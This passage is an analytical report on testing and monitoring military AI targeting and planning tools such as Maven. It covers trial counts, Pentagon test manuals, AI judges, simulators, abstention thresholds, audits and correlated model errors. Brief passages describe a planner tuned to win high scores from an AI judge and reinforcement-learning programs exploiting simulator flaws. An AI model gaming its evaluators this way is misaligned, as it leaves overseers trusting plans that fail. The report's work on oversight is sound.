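Defenders of the software can reply that commanders have always acted on reports they could not fully check. A general can order an attack because of a radar report without inspecting the radar, by judging how reliable such reports have been, whether this one fits what else she knows, and whether the attack is worth the risk. The cadets did something similar when they gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, although they knew nothing about how it worked. CSIS claims that speed does not reduce rigour, partly because people can use the Maven Smart System to validate the labels that other Maven models produce. US policy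 is compatible with the defenders' view, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson told Hendrix implies something more like supervision than a human in every loop.

Critics answer that the approval can become a formality. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* argues that a promise to keep a human in the loop may mean little, because people can trust a machine's output over contradictory information from other people. On Bateman's podcast, Manson said that it is not enough to be told that a human will always decide. The public would also need to know whether reviewers had enough time, and whether they would first doubt the machine or themselves. She told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

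Trust in a system cannot replace judgement about a particular target. Knowing that software is right 99 percent of the time doesn't help a reviewer identify the 1 percent of nominations that are wrong. Planting known errors among the nominations could show whether reviewers are judging individual targets. Reviewers who reject 60 percent of the wrong nominations and 4 percent of the correct ones are clearly using some information about the targets, while those who reject 4 percent of each do no better than if they rejected one nomination in 25 at random.

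That information can be evidence about the target, which is more useful than an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An artillery officer who does not know why a box is yellow can still judge the target if he has the picture, its date and a report from another sensor. If he has only the box and a confidence score, he can judge only the software's past record.

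## Testing before use

A new system has no past record, so a force has to create one by testing. How much testing it needs depends on what it wants to claim. For example, a detector that labels 100 pictures without a mistake could still have an error rate of 2 percent, because a detector with that rate has a 13 percent chance of getting all 100 right.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let R be the system's reliability, the chance that it gets any one trial right. If trials are independent, the chance that it gets n trials right in a row is R^n. Testers who want to claim a reliability of R with confidence C have to make the test long enough that a system at that level would pass by luck no more than 1 − C of the time:

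R^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability claimed | Error-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Showing that the error rate is a tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. At 99 percent reliability, going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the number of trials from 299 to 459.

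The 95 percent figure means that a system less reliable than claimed would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a system which has passed is as reliable as claimed is a different figure, because it also depends on how reliable such systems usually are, as in the base-rate problem discussed earlier.

By the rule of three, n trials without an error show with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. The rule applies separately to each kind of error. If a test area contains 10,000 objects, 30 of which are clinics, and the software nominates none of the clinics as targets, then n is 30 for that error, and the software could still nominate up to about one clinic in ten.

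The force in the earlier example, which would tolerate one serious error a month, could accept one wrong nomination in 1,500. To support a claim that the system meets that limit, its testers would need about 4,500 correct nominations in a row and would have to know whether each one was correct.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system that is 99.9 percent reliable would fail the 299-trial test about one time in four. Testers can support the same 99 percent claim with 473 trials and one permitted error, and the 99.9 percent reliable system would then pass 92 percent of the time. But they have to choose the number of trials and permitted errors beforehand, and limit how many times a developer can attempt the test. A system that errs once in 100 trials has only a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test, but if its developer can try 20 times, the chance of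 at least one pass rises to 64 percent.

### What counts as a trial

A ten-second video of a lorry at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames. They show the same lorry in the same light, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. Pictures from a single flight have a similar problem, since haze or a dirty lens can affect all of them.

Each environment also needs its own sample. Maven's early models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and testing them on more pictures from Afghanistan would not have revealed the difference. Suppose a detector makes no errors in 299 trials, 270 in desert and 29 in snow. The result supports a claim of 99 percent reliability for that mixture, but only 90 percent for snow.

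The number of environments grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two sensors make 24 combinations, which at 299 trials each would take 7,176 trials. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with radar, with only 12 of those combinations, but they could miss a fault that appears only in camera images of a forest in snow.

Trials must also resemble the conditions of use. A test set with as many launchers as lorries makes precision look far higher than it would be in a province where launchers are rare. Testers can correct for this by measuring recall and the false-positive rate separately, but showing that the software wrongly flags fewer than one harmless object in 10,000 requires testing it on about 30,000 of them. Correcting for the enemy's behaviour is harder, because a real enemy tries to hide, whereas a tank on a training range usually stands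 where its crew parked it.

### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out American procedures for operational test and evaluation of systems that contain AI, which means testing them with real users under realistic conditions. It took effect on December 9, 2024. It distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | The model learns from it. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance. |
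| Validation | Developers | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings. |
| Test | Developers and testers | Both measure what the trained model can do. |
| Independent test | Testers only | Testers measure how the model handles data its developers have never seen. |

The independent set must not share any items with the others. It has to include both familiar kinds of examples and out-of-distribution examples, which differ from anything in the training data. If the training pictures show launchers in the desert, the independent set might include a launcher under netting in a snowy wood, or a combine harvester that resembles a launcher. It should also include faulty inputs, such as a corrupted image.

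Banning shared items does not by itself make the test independent, because two pictures of the same lorry taken a second apart count as different items. The manual partly addresses this by suggesting that testers measure how similar the test data are to the training data and to the place where the force will use the system. It also recommends that the independent set grow until it represents operating conditions "with statistical significance". But it does not set a number of trials or a maximum error rate, so each programme has to choose its own.

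Testing then covers the model alone, the model inside the larger system, and the system with its users. The manual makes some tests of the model alone optional but requires tests of the whole system. These can reveal faults that appear only after installation, for example when engineers compress a model to fit on a drone's computer and it stops recognising small vehicles. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a good result for one does not automatically apply to the other.

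Tests with users measure accuracy, response time and how often the system does something nobody asked it to do. They also assess whether users can predict its behaviour, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers could measure the last of these by planting known errors.

Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors, but the manual covers this requirement in one line and describes no method. Testers could insert a false label, such as "command post" on a clinic, and follow it through the chain. They might find that fusion adds an unrelated radio signal to the record and the reviewer accepts it, which the detector's error rate would not show.

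Live-fire testing covers deliberate attacks and traditionally includes shooting at a vehicle to see how well it survives. For AI, the manual adds attempts to fool the model and corrupt its data. Under the manual, testers also assess whether a system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These qualities are hard to test without more exact definitions. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends turning them into measures testers can use.

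Officials on four of ten Pentagon AI projects told the Government Accountability Office that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, which is not necessarily a bad sign, because finding risks is a purpose of testing. Some of the projects were still at an early stage.

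### Planning tools fall outside the manual

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, and says it will be updated once procedures for testing them mature. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This covers Maven's image detectors, but not the language models that read reports and draft courses of action, or planning programs that learn by trial and error in a simulator. The manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, although the problem is best known from the language models it excludes.

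In July 2026, the official list of manuals from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, still showed the December 2024 edition of Manual 5000.101 with no changes. The Pentagon was still writing test rules, as it had published a new manual on cyber testing that February. No revision or replacement of Manual 5000.101 since July appears to be public.

A planning tool may combine a solver that assigns aircraft, a language model that writes the plan and a rule-based checker that adds up the fuel. The Department of Defense treats AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. Testers can therefore use standard methods on the checker and many solvers. The guidebook has no procedure for testing the language model, which is the part most likely to produce a persuasive plan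 that fails.

The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing presumably still apply, so a force may not skip the test. A team could also borrow the manual's methods. But if two teams each invent a test for the same planning tool, they could get results that nobody can compare.

CNAS warns of "hidden AI", parts of a system that use AI without the users or testers knowing. For instance, a supplier could add a language model to an established planning program and describe the change as a better search function. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose such parts.

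The manual expects test teams to get access to the training data, partly so that they can keep it out of the test. A company that sells a general-purpose language model may not agree to that, and the agencies have limited alternatives. Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said his agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

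Without access to the training data, testers cannot rule out that a model was trained on their scenarios. The risk is greater with public benchmarks such as MA-Bench, because developers may train later models on the published packets and the experts' requirements. Unpublished scenarios are safer, as long as nobody enters them into the supplier's system before the test.

### What the guidebook and frameworks add

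The Department of Defense guidebook accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can alter the output, and a model may have so many internal settings that engineers cannot trace why. Testers therefore can't assume a model that handles two similar cases will also handle a case between them. Developers also change these systems quickly, so a test result may apply to a version the force no longer uses.

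One remedy is to involve testers from the start, when they can still get a vague requirement replaced with a measurable one, such as missing no more than 5 percent of launchers in snow at a range of 3 kilometres. They then also know which pictures to collect.

The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software always has a certain property. Engineers might prove, for example, that a checker rejects every route that enters a marked no-fly area. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of successful trials, but it would cover only the areas marked on the map.

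The guidebook includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office's own frameworks for test strategies. They cover the model, its integration with other systems, its integration with people, and operational testing. The division is useful because a good result in one area does not guarantee a good result in the next. A detector may pass when tested alone and then fail in a command post because the boxes it draws around objects flicker, as Maven's did in Somalia.

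The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, lists no newer release in its entries up to April 2026.

### Accrediting computer-vision models

In September 2024, NGA launched a pilot scheme to accredit AI models that analyse imagery (NGA, 2024). Accreditation assesses how a programme developed and tested its model, so it could reveal that a team tested the model on the same images used to train it. Accreditation alone does not show how often the model is wrong in conditions such as fog.

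By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by a partner in the intelligence community, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. His staff had also set criteria for the agency's model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. He promised that accreditation would be swift, repeatable and less onerous than the approval government software normally needs.

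Whitworth told the same audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. He reported that their delays had fallen by 80 percent but gave no error rates.

In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews reported that accreditation could help companies compete for government contracts. The agency does not appear to have published the detailed criteria, the pass rate or the results for any model.

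Ninety days could be enough for a serious test of a detector. If the agency already had suitable pictures with confirmed labels, software could compare the model's answers with 30,000 of them in an afternoon. Without confirmed labels, staff would have to check about 330 objects a day to cover the same number in 90 days. It would be harder to find enough examples of rare things, such as a new type of launcher in snow. Companies and their customers would also need to know which conditions the accreditation covered, including whether it applied to drone video as well as satellite pictures.

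### Plans without an answer key

Testers can check a detector by comparing its labels with the actual vehicles. Generated courses of action are harder to check because several different plans may be good. For example, a brigade ordered to stop enemy armour at a river might defend the bridges, blow them up or ambush the tanks on the road. If the brigade carries out one of these plans, nobody learns how the other two would have gone.

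Testers can list what every sound plan must contain, as experts did for MA-Bench. This works well for clear requirements, such as enough fuel to return, but it can penalise a good idea that the experts did not foresee.

Expert graders can recognise such ideas, but they disagree. Agreement among MA-Bench's planners was only 0.42. More graders will help if the disagreement comes from occasional careless mistakes. For example, if three independent graders are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if one officer would always hold a bridge and another would always destroy it, a vote hides the dispute, and testers would do better to report both opinions and what each officer assumed about the enemy.

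Expert grading is also slow. If three officers each spend an hour on a plan, 299 plans will take each of them about seven and a half working weeks. Testing a claim of 99.9 percent reliability would take each officer a year and a half. The plans would also need to cover different scenarios, because 299 plans for the same river crossing would mostly test how the software handles that crossing.

Even a perfect planner would probably fail such a test. If the graders reject 2 percent of good plans, they have about a 0.2 percent chance of accepting 299 in a row. Testers have to measure the graders' mistakes and allow for them.

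An AI judge is much faster, but somebody has to test it too. Let v be the share of plans that are viable, a the share of viable plans that the judge passes, and b the share of unviable plans that it passes:

observed pass rate = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of viable plans and 30 percent of unviable ones. If 60 percent of a tool's plans are viable, the judge will pass 69 percent of all its plans. If 97 percent are viable, it will pass 93 percent. The judge's pass rate overstates the share of viable plans for the weaker tool and understates it for the stronger one. Testers who know how often the judge passes viable and unviable plans can calculate the true share from the overall pass rate.

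To estimate a and b, experts have to grade a sample of the same plans, and the sample needs to include many bad ones. To show that a judge passes fewer than 1 percent of unviable plans, testers would need to give it 299 unviable plans and see it reject them all. They could make some of these by damaging good plans, for example by removing a tanker or putting a unit on the wrong side of the river. Such faults may be easier to spot than the ones a planning tool makes by itself.

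The planner and the judge can also share a weakness. If both are language models that tend not to check whether a river has a ford, the judge will approve the plans that most need correction. Developers can make this worse by adjusting the planner until the judge gives its output high scores. Testers should therefore withhold the final judge from developers, as they do the independent test data.

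### Simulators that flatter the plan

A simulator avoids some of these disputes by playing the plan out, but a tool that selects the highest-scoring plan can end up choosing one that the simulator overrates. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans, each with a true 60 percent chance of success. The simulator is right on average, but its estimate for any one plan is typically off by 10 percentage points. If those errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 scores will average about 85 percent. The tool shows the commander the plan with that score, although its true chance of success is 60 percent.

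Generating more plans makes the exaggeration worse. With ten plans, the highest score would average about 75 percent. Running the winning plan again in the same simulator won't correct its score if the error comes from a wrong assumption, such as that tanks never get stuck in mud. A second simulator with unrelated errors would score the winner at 60 percent on average. Testers can therefore let the tool choose a plan with one simulator and evaluate that plan with another.

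A program trained by reinforcement learning is especially likely to exploit a mistake in the simulation. If the simulated tanks never run out of fuel, the program may learn to send them on long detours.

Manual 5000.101 allows simulation to supplement live tests, which is sensible because some live tests would risk crashing an aircraft. The Department of Defense requires three checks before testers rely on a simulation. Verification establishes whether the program calculates what its designers intended. Validation establishes whether the results are close enough to reality for the planned use. An official then accredits the simulation for that use.

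A simulator is easiest to validate on physical facts. Engineers can drive a tank through mud and compare its speed with the simulator's prediction. For a whole plan, they can record the simulator's prediction before a live exercise and compare it with the result. Predictions of an enemy commander's reaction are much harder to validate, because there are few comparable battles and the next opponent may act differently.

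CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. But any error that validation missed would affect the tests of every system that used the same tool, so testers would still need to check important claims with a different simulator or a live exercise.

### Does the whole staff decide better?

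A tool that scores well on technical tests may not improve operational performance, as CNAS also points out. Suppose a staff working alone produces a sound plan for 70 problems out of 100, and a tool does so for 80. If the staff uses the tool but rejects one suggestion in ten regardless of quality, writing its own plan each time, together they produce 79 sound plans, one fewer than the tool alone. If the staff instead rejects half of the bad suggestions and only 5 percent of the good ones, the total rises to about 86 with the same tool.

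Organisers could test the whole staff by comparing teams with and without the tool, using the same randomised, blind method as for object detection but grading the teams' final decisions. All the teams would need the same amount of practice. Some problems should include a wrong suggestion from the tool, and in others the tool should stop working halfway through, to reveal teams that have forgotten how to plan without it.

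Such trials have to be large to detect modest differences. Testers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 percent sound decisions at the usual 5 percent significance level. With only 20 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 27 percentage points. A small trial could still detect a gap as wide as the one the Air Force reported in DASH-3, but it could easily miss a ten-point gain or loss.

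Testers can use fewer people if each team solves some problems with the tool and others without it, because this removes much of the effect of differences in skill between teams. The order has to vary, since people improve with practice. The problems must also be different each time, or a team could remember the tool's answer and reuse it when working without the tool.

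## Safeguards while the system is in use

Testers can only cover the conditions they think of, and a deployed system soon meets others. A force therefore also needs ways to catch errors while the system is running. Each of these takes staff time or slows the work, and misses certain kinds of error.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

The simplest safeguard, called selective prediction or abstention, lets the software withhold an answer. The model scores each possible label for an object. If the top score is high enough, the software issues that label, and otherwise it sends the object to a person.

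Suppose a model labels 5,000 objects a day and would get 380 wrong. It issues the 4,000 labels it is confident about, of which 80 are wrong, and sends the other 1,000 objects, including the remaining 300 errors, to human reviewers. The error rate among labels issued without review is 2 percent instead of 7.6 percent, and a team of 20 reviewers has nearly ten minutes for each uncertain object.

The 80 confident errors still go through unreviewed. The workload can also jump. On a foggy day the software might decline 3,000 objects, leaving reviewers about three minutes for each when the pictures are hardest to read. If the headquarters lowers the threshold to save time, more errors get through.

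Conformal prediction is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a guarantee. For a 90 percent guarantee it works like this:

1. Engineers collect, say, 99 pictures that the model did not train on and whose true labels they know.
2. They record the score the model gave to each true label and rank these scores from highest to lowest.
3. They take the 90th score as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.20.
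4. For each new object, the software lists every label that scores at least 0.20. If the list has one label, the software issues it. If the list is longer, a person decides.

| New object | Launcher | Lorry | Tank | List | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Launcher | Software labels it |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Launcher, lorry | Goes to a person |
| C | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | All three | Goes to a person |

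If the new object comes from the same conditions as the 99 pictures, the list will contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time. This is because the true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the label is listed if its score takes one of the first 90. This holds even for a bad model, which produces longer lists.

The 90 percent is an average over all objects, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it does not carry over to subgroups. Suppose 95 percent of the objects are lorries and 5 percent are launchers. The average would still be 90 percent if the lists contained the true label for 94 percent of the lorries but only 14 percent of the launchers. If launchers later made up half of the objects, the average would fall to 54 percent, even if each kind of vehicle looked the same as before. *Pitfalls of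 Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that changing only the mix of classes in a test set was enough to break the guarantee. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each class if they have enough confirmed pictures of launchers.

A change in the pictures themselves also breaks the guarantee. If snow lowers the scores of true labels, more of them fall below 0.20 and drop off the lists, but the lists look no different. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied such failures using the change in conditions caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. On the tasks where the method failed catastrophically, the scores had shifted by 0.68 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that the old and new scores no longer overlap. Calculating that shift requires the true labels, which a force newly arrived in a country may not have.

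*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposed a correction that works with unlabelled pictures. It recovered some of the lost coverage on standard sets of small images, but it made the lists longer, so more cases would go to people. Collecting new labelled pictures in each new setting and recalculating the threshold is more dependable. About a hundred pictures would be enough for a rough threshold, whereas training an algorithm might take 10,000, so a force could do this early in a war if it had some way to confirm what the pictures show.

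### Auditing samples of the output

Abstention depends on the software's own confidence scores, so a force needs another way to find errors that received high scores. One way is a random audit, in which staff with time and independent sources re-examine a sample of finished outputs and estimate the error rate.

Suppose reviewers accept 5,000 nominations in a day, and auditors check 300 at random and find no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, or 50 wrong nominations. That assumes the auditors notice every error. If they miss a third, the rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, or 75 wrong nominations. If they miss none, ten days of clean audits would lower the limit to an average of 0.1 percent, or five wrong nominations a day, over the ten days.

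Audits are also slow. If each takes half an hour, 300 audits would take 150 hours, nearly a full day's work for a 20-person review team.

An audit of accepted nominations can find only false alarms, so auditors also have to sample rejected ones to find out whether reviewers are discarding real targets. This matters even more if developers use the reviewers' decisions to retrain the model. If reviewers keep rejecting real launchers under netting, the next version will learn to ignore them, and its agreement with reviewers will appear to improve.

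Items that the software never flagged are the hardest to audit. In the earlier example of a million items, the software missed 100 targets among roughly 989,000 unflagged items. A random sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors can do better by taking most of the sample from items that scored just below the threshold. If 60 of the missed targets were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged items, a random sample of 300 from that group would contain three or four of them on average. Part of the sample still has to come from the remaining unflagged items, because a model may give a very low score to a new type of launcher that was not in its training data.

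Auditors also need to know whether the software identified targets correctly. Analysts who examine the damage after a strike could report this, but some targets are much easier to confirm than others. Suppose 90 of 100 strikes hit the right kind of target and 10 did not. Burning rockets leave distinctive wreckage, so analysts confirm 54 of the 90. It is hard to tell who was in a burnt-out car, so they identify only 2 of the 10 mistakes. The error rate among the 56 resolved strikes is under 4 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. An accurate report would give a range of 2 to 46 percent, because any number of the 44 unresolved strikes could be mistakes.

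The verdict on a strike can also depend on who assesses it. The US military rejected Barakat's account of the strike near Barisha, and its count of civilian casualties in Somalia was a small fraction of Airwars'. Developers who retrained a model on the military's verdicts would be training it to treat those strikes as correct. They also can't use strike assessments to check the system's judgments about targets that nobody attacked.

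### Checking one language model with another

For written work such as summaries and plans, a force could give the same task to a second language model and send any disagreements to people. If each model is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of items, which is the basis for the claim that two such models make a system that is 99.75 percent accurate.

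Their errors aren't independent. If p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the models always fail together), then:

share of items both get wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 current models on two sets of questions. Here is what those values would mean for two 95 percent models working on 10,000 items:

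| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.38 | Correlation 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,205 | 9,245 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 590 | 510 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 205 | 245 |

Both models are wrong on about 2 to 2.5 percent of items, which is eight to ten times what we would expect if their errors were independent. The second model still gets the right answer on just over half of the items that the first gets wrong, so people can find those errors by checking only the 500 to 600 items on which the models disagree. But somebody has to settle each disagreement, and an automatic tie-break will sometimes pick the wrong model.

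When two models answer the same question and both are wrong, people will notice only if the answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used to grade other models overrated weaker ones, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

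Adding more models has limited benefit. Chen found that all 67 models tested on 330 mathematics problems got the same 17 (5.2 percent) wrong. No vote among those models could score above 94.8 percent, because none of them gave the right answer to those 17 problems. Seventeen is a small number, and some of them could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark every model wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

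The choice of models affects how strongly their errors are correlated, though the size of the effect is hard to predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 when they forecast events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical pairs of human forecasters. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while most of the other models tested had correlations of around 0.90 with one another. A force would therefore have to measure shared errors on its own tasks.

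Asking a second model is usually better than asking the same model twice, because different models' errors are less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates across four data sets, the error correlation was 0.73 to 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between different models.

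### Monitoring, limits and rollback

Drift monitoring compares recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The data can include image brightness, the model's scores, the number of flags, and how often the software abstains or reviewers reject its output.

Suppose reviewers normally reject 250 of 5,000 nominations a day. The daily count will usually vary by chance within about 30 of that average, so 320 rejections would be a clear warning. Small groups are harder to monitor. If only 50 of the nominations are buildings, reviewers normally reject two or three of them, and five or more rejections will happen by chance about one day in ten, so a sudden rise in outdated building records could go unnoticed for weeks.

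An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. If the number of flagged launchers drops by half, snow may be causing the detector to miss them, or the enemy may have withdrawn. If reviewers reject fewer of the software's findings, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have started clicking "accept" without checking. Somebody has to look at the pictures, including some that the software did not flag.

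The software can also apply safeguards automatically. The Department of Defense describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a decision module chooses for each input between the machine-learning model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module can check whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, whether the output is unlike any seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

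The module also makes mistakes. Suppose 250 of 5,000 inputs come from untested conditions. A module that recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly diverts 5 percent of the other 4,750 will miss 25 and send about 460 inputs to the alternative, about half of them needlessly. The guidebook tells testers to check whether the module recognises untrustworthy cases in time, whether the switch works in both directions, and whether the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, testers must also assess that person's fatigue, attention, response time and bias.

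If something goes wrong, investigators need a log of the original input, the model version, the prompt, the age of every record the software used, the output, what the reviewer saw and did, and how long the review took. The log has to store the output itself because a language model may give a different answer when investigators run it again. Such a log could show whether software proposed the school in Minab as a target or copied an existing entry, but it would not have prevented the strike.

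Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. That version has to be available and still suit present conditions, and the staff have to find everything the faulty version affected. If the faulty version ran for three days at 5,000 nominations a day, they have to find 15,000 nominations and any plans and fused records based on them, which they can't do without provenance data.

### Retesting after a change of language model

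The Pentagon has had to replace a language model during a war. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude. The Maven Smart System contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a source told Reuters in March (Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026)). One contractor expected recertification to take months, and the head of a security company said it could take 12 to 18 months.

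In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of all classified systems had also moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. His reported remarks include no error rates for the old or new models. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

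A better average score would not prove that replacing the old model with a new one was safe. Suppose the old model handled 180 of 200 saved cases correctly and the new one handles 184. The new model may have fixed 14 old errors and introduced 10 new ones. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way. Staff who have learned to look for the old model's mistakes may not notice the 10 new ones.

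Several other parts of the system depend on the language model and need retesting with it:

| Part | What can change | How to retest it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | The new model follows an instruction differently or writes coordinates in another format | Rerun saved cases and compare them one by one |
| Abstention threshold | A score of 0.9 no longer means the same thing | Recalculate it from labelled examples |
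| Cross-check | The new model shares more errors with the model that checks it | Count shared errors on the same questions |
| Content filter | It refuses or cuts off different texts | Run realistic reports, including violent ones |
| Reviewers | They trust the new model too much or too little | Plant known errors and measure the catch rate again |

The object detectors are separate models, so they do not need new tests of their own. The arithmetic in a rule-based plan checker does not need new tests either. The whole chain still needs a trial run, because a new model could, for example, leave out a fuel figure that the checker needs.

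Testers will have to repeat this work often. War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and that by May it had approved eight suppliers for its most secret networks. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would face one about every 11 days. The same article argues that the Pentagon relies on the suppliers' own benchmarks and has no office able to test generative AI independently on the scale required. As of February, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

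### What is in use and what is planned

Public evidence that armed forces use these safeguards is uneven. Official statements document the use of several language models, but Michael said the purpose was to keep the Pentagon from depending on one model that might fall behind its rivals. He did not describe using one model to check another. One US official told DefenseScoop that he refuses to look at his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to make people learn the tool. This adds a second check, but a weak one if the same model wrote the draft.

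At least some staff also have a manual fallback. After the order to drop Claude, they went back to searching large data sets with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a change an official described as wasteful. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir's functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target are also in use, but the company has not published what share of errors they catch.

The evidence that runtime assurance is in use is weaker, because the guidebook explains how to test it but does not show that Maven or any other fielded system has it.

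In March 2026, the Pentagon was still looking to buy a system for automatic retesting. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for a "harness" that would test new models on military tasks as they come out. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the harness should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, simulate failing networks, and attack the models with hostile prompts. If it works as described, it could shorten many of the retests in the table, though people would still have to write the test cases and decide what counts as a good answer.

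DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is working on a longer-term solution. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency's CLARA programme, launched in February 2026, aims to combine machine learning and automated reasoning in a single system that gives logical proofs for its conclusions. DARPA considers the current practice of attaching a reasoning program to a finished language model too weak. CLARA was inviting research proposals at the time, so any fielded product is probably years away. Its proofs would still depend on the accuracy of the data.

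## Rules, law and enforcement

Several rules each require the Pentagon to do some of the testing, monitoring and retesting of a system like Maven, but no single rule requires all three from detector to finished plan. Pentagon officials can change or waive some of these rules.

| Rule | Force | Reach over software that recommends targets or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | Governs the people who plan and decide attacks, whatever tools they use |
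| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Applies only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon policy | Covers image detectors but not language models |
| Responsible AI memo, 2021 | Guidance | Covers all military AI |
| Intelligence Community Directive 505 | Intelligence agencies' policy | Covers the agencies' AI |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, sections 6602 and 6603 | Statute | Cover AI that intelligence agencies buy, build or use |

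### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision support?

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes weapon systems that use software for "cueing potential targets to operators", which is roughly what the yellow boxes on Maven's map do.

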